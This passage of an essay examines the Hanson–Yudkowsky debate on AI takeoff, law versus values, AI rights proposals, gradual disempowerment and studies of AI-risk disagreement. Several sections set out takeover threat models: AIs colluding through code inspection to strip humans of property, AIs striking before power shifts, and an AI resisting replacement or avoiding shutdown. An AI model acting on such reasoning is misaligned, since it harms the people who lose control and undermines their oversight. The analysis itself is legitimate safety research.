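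In 2023 Hanson proposed a version of the scheme aimed at foom, in which courts would punish smaller accidents that resemble the start of a takeover. They would multiply the damages for each warning sign, such as the AI deceiving its owners or fighting them for control of itself. If each sign tripled the damages, an accident with four signs would cost the developer 81 times the usual amount. Developers would then pay in advance for a disaster that no court could punish afterwards, but only if small accidents happened first. Such accidents would probably happen if many firms improved their AIs gradually, but an AI that rose from obscurity to dominance in a few weeks might not cause any beforehand.

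### Law before values

Hanson made his general case on 10 October 2009 in *Prefer Law to Values*. He had asked his students what sort of robots they would like, and most wanted weak, stupid ones that people could easily kill. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. Two dozen experts at a workshop that month were more willing to accept powerful robots, but most thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

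Hanson thought people should judge robots as they would judge a country they had to move to. They would not look for a country full of short and sickly people, or choose one from a survey of national values. They would want friends, good things at low prices, and safety from robbery and murder. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, he thought, the best ones are productive and keep the law. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell and, like someone choosing a place to retire, will mostly need neighbours who respect their property.

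Hanson expected the future to be so rich that a small share would buy a comfortable life. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept 1 per cent of it, they would have ten times as much as the whole world has today. But they would have to compete with rich AIs for land and energy, so their comfort would also depend on the prices of those things.

Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* drew two good objections. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* accepts that trading partners can have different tastes without harming each other, but argues that an AI that wanted people to get what they want would be far better than one that only traded with them. A reader of the post asked why anyone who could make robots value obeying the law would not also give them other good values. Hanson's position is therefore most useful if builders can't reliably choose an AI's values. In that case,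 it depends on AIs obeying the law because doing so serves their interests, whatever else they want.

### "Statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans"

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on "Wrapping Up" that evolution gave people a sense of honour, and that this is largely why they keep agreements with trading partners they could cheat. If people were truly selfish, he argued, the economy would fall apart or need vastly more policing. He mentioned failed states such as Zimbabwe, where police routinely stopped buses and took bribes from the passengers. Truly selfish police, he said, would shoot the passengers and loot the bodies, unless they expected to get more bribes from them later.

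Yudkowsky believed that selfish AIs could cooperate well with one another. Selfish people would struggle to do so because no one can watch everybody who might betray him. An AI could monitor all its investments at once and inspect the source code of its advisers, so it would not need trading partners with a sense of honour. He thought AIs would therefore find it "a trivial coordination problem" to write people out of the system. He described people, from the AIs' point of view, as slow as statues, defenceless and contributing nothing.

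This fear does not require a local takeoff. Suppose a thousand projects improve at the same rate and none gets far ahead, as Hanson predicted. The AIs as a group would still be far ahead of people, and they could agree among themselves to take what people own. Yudkowsky said this was why he feared fooms that were not local.

Hanson replied that most economists disagreed with Yudkowsky about how people coordinate. He argued that selfish people would find it harder to cooperate locally, where evolved feelings help, but could cooperate on a large scale just as easily because that depends on institutions. AIs would need institutions too, and he thought it "far from easy" to exterminate humans while preserving those institutions. He also asked why an AI must be completely selfish just because nobody had designed it to be friendly.

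Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the members of a legal order can exclude one group and still trust the law among themselves. Economists and psychologists could find out how much human trade depends on honour and how much on courts, but that would not settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky was describing AIs that could trust one another without relying on either.

### Could the powerful exclude one group and stop there?

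In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a follow-up to his 2009 post, Hanson explained why he thought this would be difficult. He quoted an essay he wrote in 1994, in which he considered what would happen if short people revolted tonight and killed all the tall people. They don't, because they know that blond people might be next, and because some of their best friends are tall. People who want to prey on a small group must put effort into organising, and their success makes it easier to prey on the next group. The intended victims may hear of the plan, retaliate against its leaders or suggest other targets. For these reasons, Hanson thought, nobody exterminates retired people, although they could all be called useless parasites. One reader doubted that genocide is so rare, given the last two hundred years.

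Hanson did not mention that workers also have a personal interest in treating retired people well, because they expect to grow old themselves. AIs would not have this reason to treat humans well, since they do not expect to become human.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines which of these protections would survive if the powerful felt no sympathy. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to take the victim's side in any smaller conflict. Two deterrents protect that commitment without relying on kindness. First, a plotter has to recruit a majority before anyone reports him, and the people he approaches risk punishment even for keeping quiet. Second, if the plot succeeds, everyone expects the next one to be easier, so many possible recruits should fear that they will be among the next victims.

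If the AIs fear one another at all, the second deterrent protects people better when they have little worth taking. If AIs own 99 per cent of everything and seize the 1 per cent that people own, dividing it in proportion to what they already have, each becomes about 1 per cent richer. An AI that cares only about its expected wealth should refuse to take part if the precedent adds more than a 1 per cent chance that it will later lose everything. If people own half of everything, seizing it doubles each AI's wealth, and the AI should join in unless the added risk is above 50 per cent.

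Competing AIs might loot humans without fearing one another if everyone can see where the looting will stop. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that an obvious boundary between victims and looters makes it easier to recruit a majority, since everyone can guess which side the others will join. It also makes the seizure look like a special case that need not lead to another. The line between biological people and machines is clearer than most lines between human groups. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, another of Hanson's posts, therefore advises people to live intermingled with robots and share the institutions that keep the peace. Ems would blur the line, because an em remembers a human life and may have living human relatives. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger in the em future he forecast than in one where people build AIs from scratch.

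If AIs want to exclude people from legal protection, being able to inspect one another's code would help them do it. An AI organizing the plot could check each recruit before revealing the plan, so it would have less reason to fear informers. The AIs could also prove to one another that they would stop after taking people's property. But AIs that wanted to protect everyone's property could use the same methods to verify promises to protect it. Whether people kept their property would still depend on which promise the AIs preferred.

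Hanson himself thought AIs might set aside some property claims. He imagined that a few "ancients", people from our time who survive into the far future, might hold legal rights to most of its income. He did not expect anyone to enforce such enormous claims, but he thought AIs would probably enforce modest ones, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. When Yudkowsky asked him to explain how a poor majority of AIs would reject the old legal system, Hanson said he would consider writing a post on it.

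Yudkowsky had found a weak point in the argument. If AIs can cancel a large claim without losing their trust in property, they could cancel a small one too, so people are safe only if the small claim isn't worth the trouble. But humans own nearly everything today, and their share would have to shrink to a tiny part of the economy without tempting the AIs to seize it on the way.

### The Cherokees and the Amish

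The removal of the Cherokee from Georgia is a historical test of whether the law can fail one group while still working for others. In the 1820s the Cherokee Nation held land in northern Georgia that white settlers wanted, and in 1829 news of gold brought in prospectors. The Cherokees had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper, and they traded with their white neighbours. Georgia extended its laws over their territory but barred them from testifying against white people in court. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to its white citizens by lottery. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees to move west, and historians often estimate that about 4,000 of some 16,000 died.

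Georgia's courts kept enforcing contracts and deeds for white citizens, including deeds to the land they had won in the lottery. Hanson was right that a successful seizure encourages others, since the federal government also removed the Choctaws, Creeks and Chickasaws during the 1830s. But the removals stopped at a visible boundary, and a white farmer had little reason to fear that he would be next. The Cherokees' trade with their neighbours did not save them. Hanson could object that they were a separate nation and did not share a legal system with the settlers, but Georgia imposed its own law on them and used it to stop them from defending themselves in court.

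The Amish of Pennsylvania also own land that others want. They farm with horses, refuse military service and traditionally avoid lawsuits, and their dress and language make them easy to recognise. Yet they have kept their farms since the eighteenth century. In 1961 tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer who refused on religious grounds to pay Social Security tax. After a public outcry, Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from the tax in 1965.

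So an obvious boundary does not always lead to plunder. But the Amish are citizens who can use the same courts as everyone else, and they grow food and pay other taxes. Many Americans also sympathised with Byler, so his case can't show how much the law would have protected him without that sympathy. The Cherokee case is better evidence on the question dividing Hanson and Yudkowsky, because it shows that a legal order can expel a group and carry on. It doesn't show how likely this is, and AIs without human prejudices might be less inclined to expel anyone.

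### Bargaining with machines that keep getting stronger

If AIs and people cannot count on law, they might still avoid war by making a bargain. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard theory in which two sides can either divide some resources or fight over them. Suppose the resources are worth 100, the AIs have a 70 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. The AIs can expect 60 from fighting and people can expect 20. Any division that gives the AIs between 60 and 80 is better for both sides than a war.

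Goldstein expects such bargains to fail more often between AIs and people than between states. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do, and the two sides may interpret the same evidence differently. If the AIs think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning and people think they have an even chance, the AIs will demand at least 80 per cent of what is in dispute and people will demand at least 40 per cent, so no division can satisfy both.

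Even if people and AIs agree about the odds of winning a war, those odds will change as AIs improve. Suppose everyone expects the AIs' chance of winning to rise to 95 per cent next year. The AIs could then expect 85 from a war, so they would have no reason to leave people more than 15. People who expect 20 from fighting now may attack before the balance shifts, unless the AIs can bind themselves to today's terms. A war may also be hard to limit once it starts, because AIs may have no cities or civilians that both sides could agree to spare.

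Goldstein suggests that people could measure AI abilities better, limit their growth, and admit AIs to democratic institutions. He also suggests giving AIs territory, so that both sides have a border to respect. Hanson's advice implies the opposite, since a separate territory would make the division between AIs and people more obvious. Which proposal is safer depends on whether the greater danger is a war between two organised sides or a majority turning on a minority in a mixed society.

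Readers of an online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that neither AIs nor people are likely to form a united side, and that an AI disaster may be more like a hurricane than a rival people can negotiate with. Goldstein replied to the first objection that AIs need only act together well enough to compete with human states. He limits his theory to AIs with roughly human levels of power, and writes that it does not apply to far stronger AIs, just as it does not apply to people who step on anthills. So his bargains might help people through the early period that Hanson described, but they can't protect people's retirement afterward.

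### Would people be safer if AIs had rights?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes conflict between people and AIs more likely because it treats AIs as the property of the companies that make them. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent, so the AI has a reason to resist. Each side does best by disabling the other first, even though both would be better off at peace. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down is not credible, since people might break it when AIs become more capable.

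Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. A contract in which people and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because the victims could not sue afterwards. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as one in which people provide computing power in return for a cure for cancer. Each deal would give both sides something to lose by fighting. Suppose an AI gains 5 from every round of trade and could gain 60 by attacking once. If trade has a 95 per cent chance of continuing after each round, the AI can expect to gain 100 from trading, so it should keep trading. If the chance is 90 per cent, it can expect only 50, so it should attack.

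The argument therefore works only if people have something to sell for a long time. Salib and Goldstein reply that even if AIs become better at everything, people may keep a comparative advantage, meaning that they give up less than AIs do to perform certain tasks. Suppose an AI can do either 100 units of research or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can do one unit of research or one repair. The AI gives up ten units of research for each repair and the person gives up only one, so both gain if the AI trades the person five units of research for a repair. The person might still earn too little to buy food and energy. The AI might also gain more by taking his land than by trading with him, and then only the law would protect him.

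Some recent proposals would give AIs a fuller legal status. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable status could give advanced AIs a reason to cooperate with people. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the fear that giving AIs rights would prevent people from shutting down a dangerous one. It argues that courts could use due process and balance the AI's rights against human rights, as they already do in conflicts between people. This seems workable for an AI that misbehaves slowly, but a court might not act in time if an AI became dangerous within days.

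*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a contract under which each AI would have an inalienable right to own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power it needs to exist. AIs would have a reason to keep the contract because it would protect them from one another as well as from people. This is very close to Hanson's argument and faces the same objection, that AIs that value protection from one another could sign a contract that leaves people out. *Against Coercion* also leaves open how to count AIs that can copy themselves, which would matter a great deal if every copy had a right to computing power.

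### Losing power without a breach of the law

The Cherokees lost their land to people who wanted it, but people could also lose control of their future without anyone planning it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, firms and governments will have less reason to look after people. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, can more easily ignore its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do now.

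In this account, each loss of influence makes the next one easier. Companies that use AI grow richer and spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws help them grow faster. AIs may also produce more of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want. No AI has to steal anything or seek power, and the law could remain in force throughout. People might keep legal title to their houses while taxes, rents and energy prices rose beyond what they could pay.

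Hanson's defence against plunder doesn't help here, because the change never violates property rights and so gives AIs no reason to fear for their own. His idea of people as pensioners is a partial answer, since people who own shares in the new economy would grow richer with it. But many people own no shares, and the value of the shares others own depends on laws about taxes and dividends that somebody has to keep in place. Real pensioners can vote to protect their incomes, but Kulveit and his co-authors doubted that people's votes would still have influence once governments no longer needed people's work.

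## What each man would want if the other's forecast were right

Hanson trusted law and property partly because he did not expect any AI to get far enough ahead to ignore them. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to end up in charge anyway, which is partly why he wanted one benevolent power. So it is hard to tell how much of his preference each man would keep if his forecast changed.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as Yudkowsky's claim that one AI could rise from obscurity to dominance within weeks. A value is a view about what would be good, such as the view that a trillion comfortable lives are better than ten trillion hard ones. Nothing we learn about AI could contradict that view. A political temperament is a lasting tendency to trust or fear central authority. Chris, the reader who was terrified of absolute power, showed such a temperament, and no forecast about AI would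 have changed it.

People rarely know whether temperament or a forecast is behind their view. One way to find out is to ask for their conditional preference, which is what they would want if a given forecast were true, however unlikely they think it is. Suppose a woman says she opposes a dam because she expects it to flood her village. If she would support it once engineers convinced her that the village would stay dry, her opposition rested on the forecast. If she would still oppose it, she has another reason, which she may not have noticed.

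Two people who would want the same thing under the same forecast can still give opposite advice. Suppose both think that a project to build a friendly AI is worth 10 if a local takeoff is coming and −2 if it isn't, because it would then alarm rivals for nothing. Someone who puts the chance of a local takeoff at 70 per cent values the project at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. Someone who puts it at 5 per cent values the project at 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.4. The project has positive value if the chance is above one in six, so they would agree about the project if they agreed on whether the chance is that high.

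In 2008 Yudkowsky asked Hanson for a conditional preference, which he called a line of retreat. He had described the technique in *Leave a Line of Retreat*, posted on 25 February that year. A man who dreads losing his job may be unable to judge how likely that is until he has worked out how long his savings would last and what other jobs he could get. He can then look at the evidence more calmly. Yudkowsky claimed only that picturing a different world makes the arguments easier to judge. When LessWrong ran the post again, a reader objected that picturing such a world is no argument that we live in it, which is true but doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim.

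### The ring on the pedestal

Hanson first answered that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight to win or, failing that, to help the people who most shared his values win. Yudkowsky said this was no line of retreat. He compared it to a theist saying that, if there were no God, he would try to ignore the void in his heart. Yudkowsky had asked about a sudden lead by one project, and Hanson had answered as if that meant total war. Yudkowsky said he would settle for one sentence that separated the two, such as a call for regulation to slow AI down while people improved human intelligence.

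Hanson then said that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he "might well join" the coalition. He pointed out that his summary of Yudkowsky's forecast had already accepted its conclusion that people who can't stop others from trying to build such an AI should try to be first with a friendly one. He had trouble with the steps leading to that conclusion, above all the idea of an AI that doubles its abilities in about an hour.

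Two weeks later Yudkowsky pressed harder in "Not Taking Over the World," imagining that someone hands Hanson unlimited power, which he can use with perfect precision and no side effects. Yudkowsky then ruled out the usual objections. Hanson could not say that he had to watch or restrain his enemies, since nobody could threaten him. He could not say that any AI he built would have interests of its own and become humanity's trading partner, since he could build a device that gave people things but had no interests or experiences. Nor could he say that a law protecting everyone's freedom must also protect the freedom of "Fred the Deranged" to give himself electric shocks all day, since such precise power could protect everybody's freedom except Fred's.

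Hanson answered with a scene from Tolkien. The ring of power lies on a pedestal, a dozen people of all races stand around it, and whoever takes it first becomes invincible. If he thought the group could not make a deal and somebody was about to grab the ring, he would take it himself, provided he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it. Once he had the ring, he would think very carefully, decide whom to ask for advice, and listen.

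Yudkowsky complained that he had asked what Hanson would do with the ring, not whether he would take it. He then asked what Hanson would tell the economist Tyler Cowen to do if Cowen had the ring and Hanson were one of his advisers. Hanson said he would tell him to make no sudden moves. He asked whether thinking about the problem couldn't wait until it arose, since working out an answer now to something so unlikely was "very expensive". He had no complaint about Yudkowsky's plans for the ring, and approved of somebody working on them even if the chance of needing them was rather small. He objected only that if too many people overrated that chance, they would neglect more likely futures. He felt the same way about global warming, which he thought was real and deserved attention but was too prominent.

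The disagreement is about probability and how to spend scarce attention. If Hanson accepted Yudkowsky's forecast, his opposition would turn into support, which is what one would expect if the difference in forecasts had been producing it. Even his plan for using the ring is closer to Yudkowsky's than it looks, since the 2004 proposal also puts off the large decisions until a better-informed judgment is available. The two men differed over when the thinking has to happen. A ring's owner can consult his friends before using it, but in Yudkowsky's forecast an AI's builders must settle its goals before it begins to rise, so this difference also rests on a forecast.

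The test was easier on Hanson than it appears, because granting a local takeoff rules out the future he preferred. In the ring story somebody is about to rule everyone, and he has to choose between a ruler he trusts and one he doesn't. Someone who deeply dislikes central power could make the same choice, so it doesn't show whether Hanson would give up competition for a benevolent singleton if he could have either one without a war. He came closest to that question when he remarked that it was "not obvious" people would reject a singleton if they could choose the sort they wanted, but he never said which he would choose himself.

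### Yudkowsky without a foom

Yudkowsky wrote that if minds turn out to be unable to improve themselves quickly enough to take over, he would try to get uploads (Hanson's ems) to set up a central constitutional system. Its root account would be controlled by majority vote, and the uploads' descendants would not have to burn the cosmic commons. In a later comment he added that if he thought a fast takeoff impossible, he would also work on human intelligence enhancement, uploading and kinds of AI that don't take off, and would do more to promote cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope of reviving them.

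| | If one project can suddenly get far ahead | If AI improves gradually in many places |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Make a deal if possible; otherwise perhaps join the coalition building a friendly AI | Competition among many parties under shared law and property |
| Yudkowsky | Build a friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one | A constitutional authority that ems set up and control by vote |

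Hanson's answer changes between the two columns, while Yudkowsky wants a common authority in both. Yudkowsky's answer in the second column is the more revealing of his two, because a gradual takeoff could lead to either one dominant AI or many competitors. The obvious conclusion is that Hanson's preference came from his forecast and Yudkowsky's from his temperament.

But Yudkowsky had a second forecast, which nobody had asked him to set aside. He expected independent powers to waste their resources on weapons and a race for the stars, and the speed of AI progress has little bearing on that. To find out whether his preference came from temperament, someone would have had to ask what he would want if progress were slow and independent powers could also settle space without waste, as Shulman later argued that patient colonists might. He said that a satisfactory future needs certain stable global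 properties "if not a singleton", so he would presumably have been satisfied with a treaty that secured them. This suggests that he did not want central authority for its own sake.

Torture is a harder case, because two people can accept all the same forecasts about it and still choose differently. Suppose that one in a million star-system owners would torture captive minds, and that there are ten million independent owners. Under competition, the chance that none of them does it is then about 0.005 per cent, and the expected share of systems with torture is one in a million. Suppose also that a singleton has a 1 per cent chance of falling into the hands of such a person, who would torture minds in every system, and that otherwise torture never happens. Someone who above all wants torture never to happen should choose the singleton, but someone who wants as little of it as possible on average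 should choose competition, where the expected amount is 10,000 times smaller.

Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted the worst horrors to "never happen in the first place". Chris was more afraid of the one chance in a hundred. Different numbers would change the point at which each gave way, but they would still disagree about how to weigh a small certain evil against a vast unlikely one. Of the differences in the 2008 record, this is the closest to one that no forecast could remove. It is about risk at least as much as government.

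### What Hanson's wording may show

Hanson made his concessions in reply to direct questions. When he chose his own words, he wrote of a declaration of total war and of a God who would rule everyone. Eleven days after he said he might join the coalition, he was still warning that people would see the project as an act of war. If his only doubt had been about probability, one would expect him to call the plan admirable but probably unnecessary. He may also have disliked the plan itself, though his answers to hypothetical questions did not show it.

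Most of this can be explained more charitably, because Hanson was usually predicting how other people would react. He expected the same reaction to himself when he imagined the others killing him on his way to the ring. The image of God is harder to explain this way. Yudkowsky guessed that Hanson was picturing the result of a successful friendly AI very differently from how he did, and that this was a likely source of "emotional fuel".

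In a comment under "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky offered another explanation through an analogy. A libertarian tells some socialist friends he is shocked that they want babies to starve, and they answer that only he has mentioned starving babies. He might even be right that their policies would starve babies, but he ought to notice that they don't believe it, and that this is what he has to argue about. Yudkowsky said that he had talked about large local jumps in ability and Hanson had leapt to total war. On this account they differed about what a given technology would cause, which is a separate question from how fast it would arrive or whether war is bad. Hanson had expected everyone to share his "mild horror" at encouraging total war, and he was surprised to find himself defending that reaction.

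### An individualist who wants guarantees

Yudkowsky, like Hanson, was by temperament closer to fearing authority than loving it. He called himself "strongly individualistic" and wrote that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and tried to do things on his behalf. He cited a finding from happiness research that people are happier when they steer their own lives. The plan he proposed went against these inclinations, which is some evidence that he came to it by argument.

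His individualism may also have led him there. A person who hates having others run his life may want a guarantee that nobody can ever do so again. A world of contending powers cannot give the weak that guarantee, but Yudkowsky's singleton is supposed to protect them from their neighbours. Hanson's competition protects people from one overmighty ruler, so an individualist could prefer either future, depending on whether he thinks such a ruler or his neighbours are more likely to push him around.

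Moral philosophy could also divide the two men, regardless of their feelings about government, if Shulman was right that Hanson counted total satisfaction and Yudkowsky the average. Suppose that ten trillion ems live lives worth 1 each in the competitive future, and one trillion live lives worth 5 each under a singleton that limits population. The competitive future has the higher total, ten trillion to five trillion, but the singleton's has the higher average, 5 to 1.

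Shulman also noticed that Hanson seemed uneasy about minds that are happy to serve, which he had called zombies, yet seemed to prefer minds obsessed with copying themselves. Shulman couldn't see why someone who counts satisfied preferences should rank one obsession above the other. Hanson denied taking any moral position, so these preferences are Shulman's inferences and not views Hanson had defended. Shulman also thought that moral uncertainty, which Yudkowsky seemed to feel more strongly, favours a singleton, because a singleton can dissolve itself if people come to regret it, while nobody can call back a wave of colonists. This is a good argument for keeping options open, but it assumes that the singleton is willing to dissolve itself, and a bad one might not be.

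### Two charges of bias

Each man also suspected that something other than evidence was shaping the other's forecast. On 8 December Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's models are full of opaque agents, "little black boxes" that behave like people but cost less to make. Nobody in the models ever opens a box to enlarge the brain inside or redesign it. He thought this had a "distinctly economic zeitgeist". He also doubted Hanson's stated reason for rejecting his ideas, that they used "unvetted abstractions", concepts nobody had tested against experience.

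To check whether Hanson was applying this rule evenly, Yudkowsky compared one of his own models with one of Hanson's. He supposed that in ordinary history computing power grows exponentially, so that y = eᵗ. If the researchers run on the computers they are improving, faster machines speed up the research, and dy/dt = eʸ. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches C. Yudkowsky claimed only that the model would hold for as long as computing would otherwise have kept growing exponentially. Hanson's model came from a paper he had written on economic growth with machine workers. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who ignored the conclusions and compared only the mathematics would not find Hanson's model better tested, and might find Yudkowsky's simpler.

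Hanson replied that most readers were in no position to judge. He said that thousands of specialists had spent decades testing models of economic growth, and that he had given detailed reasons for finding Yudkowsky's unsatisfactory. Yudkowsky answered that all the specialists' experience was with humans. Both men wanted an impartial referee but struggled to find one. Yudkowsky suggested Miller, but Hanson wasn't sure Miller had done much research on growth and proposed a colleague, Garrett Jones. Yudkowsky asked whether Jones had already heard Hanson's side. Jones had read Hanson's paper and liked it. Yudkowsky eventually agreed to look at an email Jones had written about one of Yudkowsky's posts.

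Some readers agreed with Yudkowsky about economists. One argued that economists study competition among people whose families, reputations and feelings restrain them, and then credit competition itself with the good results. On this view, this habit is harmless until the competitors are machines without those restraints.

Hanson countered that Yudkowsky's forecast makes too good a story. He contrasted his own "dry account" of small individuals and impersonal forces with a "grand inspiring saga" in which everything depends on a few heroes. He admitted that his scene with the ring was very dramatic too, and said that people are biased to overestimate how likely such stories are. Yudkowsky protested that he told himself a different story, in which every idea he invents is wrong and he is his own enemy. He had already acknowledged that others could suspect him of refusing, for emotional reasons,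 to accept a future in which AIs with arbitrary goals do most of the work and old laws protect people.

Even if one of these charges is true, it doesn't show that the forecast is false, because an economist can be right about competition for bad reasons. The charge affects only how much we should trust the forecaster's word, as one of Yudkowsky's examples helps to explain. If a reliable observer says there is an 80 per cent chance that a fair coin landed heads, she must have seen evidence that favours heads by four to one, and we should move our own estimate even if she doesn't tell us what she saw. If we learn that she says "heads" whenever she feels hopeful, we can't learn anything about the coin from her word. It may still have landed heads, and if she shows it to us, her hopefulness no longer matters.

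So evidence of temperament is a reason to discount a person's unexplained confidence, but not an argument we can check for ourselves. Yudkowsky's feeling that AI must contain cliffs and Hanson's feeling that it can't are examples of such confidence. Yudkowsky thought that if two people really tried to settle which of them was more biased, they would find that the argument "trails off into psychoanalysis and noise".

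### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute has since tested on a larger scale whether people who disagree about AI would agree if they shared their evidence. In April and May 2023 it had two opposed groups work together, and in 2024 it published the study as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk", which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarise in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism movement. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction tournaments, and two specialists. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and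 the median concerned participant 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, at 0.10 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. At the end the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The arguments had little to do with even that small change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because of the attention AI risk had begun to receive from officials and the public after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the disagreement.

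The participants also searched for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would discover an AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Their long-run forecasts were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

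Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of this to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group noted that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one, such as ours, arrived. Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed in nearly the same way fifteen years earlier, when Hanson distrusted untested abstractions and Yudkowsky compared AI with the first human minds.

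This kind of worldview, however, is a habit of reasoning about the future, not a feeling about who should rule. A person can deeply doubt the forecast and still want what the other side wants. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether there was a 25 per cent chance of disaster or a 1 per cent chance that most of humanity would die, since both were far too high. The study had 22 participants, whom the institute picked because they disagreed, so it can't show how common any of this is. Stubbornness isn't limited to disputes about AI, either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, on all sorts of subjects, said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs.

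Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar result without bringing the disputants together. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and technologists, and used three language models to break each guest's statements about AI into chains of premises. Each premise was a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and identified the premises on which the two first diverged. In about 7,500 conflicting pairs, causal claims accounted for 40 per cent of these divergences, compared with 29 per cent of all premises. Forecasts accounted for 26 per cent, compared with 11 per cent of premises, and values for 11 per cent, compared with 17 per cent of premises.

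One of their pairs disagrees much as Hanson and Yudkowsky did in 2008. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for any single party to gain a lasting, decisive advantage. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential disaster. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how gradually AI's abilities will arrive and whether people can recover from failures.

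Koçak and colleagues considered the objection that people leave their values unspoken. Guests did leave about 42 per cent of their value premises implicit, and the models tried to reconstruct these from the rest of the argument. Values also played a bigger part when guests argued about AI companions, although that sample was too small for a firm conclusion. A more important limit here is that the method finds where two arguments diverge but can't show why one guest found a forecast believable and another didn't. Koçak and colleagues also warn that disagreements which now rest mostly on forecasts may harden into conflicts of identity.

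### Does worldview decide what people fear?

In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed that people fear the dangers that threaten the way of life they favour. Individualists, who want markets and private choices left alone, tend to play down risks that would justify regulation. Egalitarians, who distrust powerful firms, tend to take the same risks seriously. According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), this theory implies that a person's fears of quite different hazards should rise and fall together, because they stem from one outlook. The study looks for this pattern by grouping American adults in a national Pew survey by how they see AI's risks and benefits, then comparing the groups' worries about road safety. Finding it would not prove the theory, since a generally anxious person would also worry about both AI and road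 safety.

Evidence links people's outlook to their opinions. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, which surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers, found that individualism, egalitarianism, general dislike of risk and distrust of technology were all important in explaining attitudes to AI. *Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World*, a study of 150,000 people in 142 countries, found that people in more individualistic countries see less risk in daily life, even after allowing for what they have personally experienced. Because the second study concerns national cultures and everyday dangers, it gives no reason to expect that Hanson, because he likes markets, would worry less about AI than Yudkowsky, another American individualist.

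Two of the surveys bear more directly on the 2008 dispute. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between packages of AI rules that differed in their aim, the mode of regulation and the level at which it operates. Respondents who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity cared much more about safety relative to innovation than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity. Their view of the risk made less difference to the mode and level they preferred. In the American survey, people who expected more benefit from AI were more favourable to its use, but this did not drive their attitudes to governing it.

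Both results suggest that beliefs about AI influence what people want rules to achieve more than who they think should make them. If that also holds for debaters, one could expect Hanson and Yudkowsky to still prefer different institutions even after agreeing on a forecast. But the surveys asked about ordinary regulation, not a choice between a world of rivals and a singleton. Respondents were also grouped by beliefs they already held, so a third factor, such as trust in government, could explain the pattern.

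Cultural theory raises a more serious difficulty for the test of conditional preferences. *Cultural values, risk characteristics, and risk perceptions of controversial issues* (2024) combines it with research on the features that make a hazard frightening, in models where people's values affect how they perceive risk. If something like this happens with AI, temperament influences the forecast itself. A man's dislike of central power might lead him to put the chance of a local takeoff at 1 per cent when the evidence would justify 10. If he were then asked to suppose that the takeoff is certain, he would answer exactly as an unbiased person would, because his dislike affected only his estimate, and the question sets that estimate aside. Hanson's willingness to join the coalition is therefore consistent with a temperament that had already lowered his estimate. Likewise, Yudkowsky's fear of an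 ungoverned future could have raised his estimate of how badly competition would go.

### Carlsmith on trust and control

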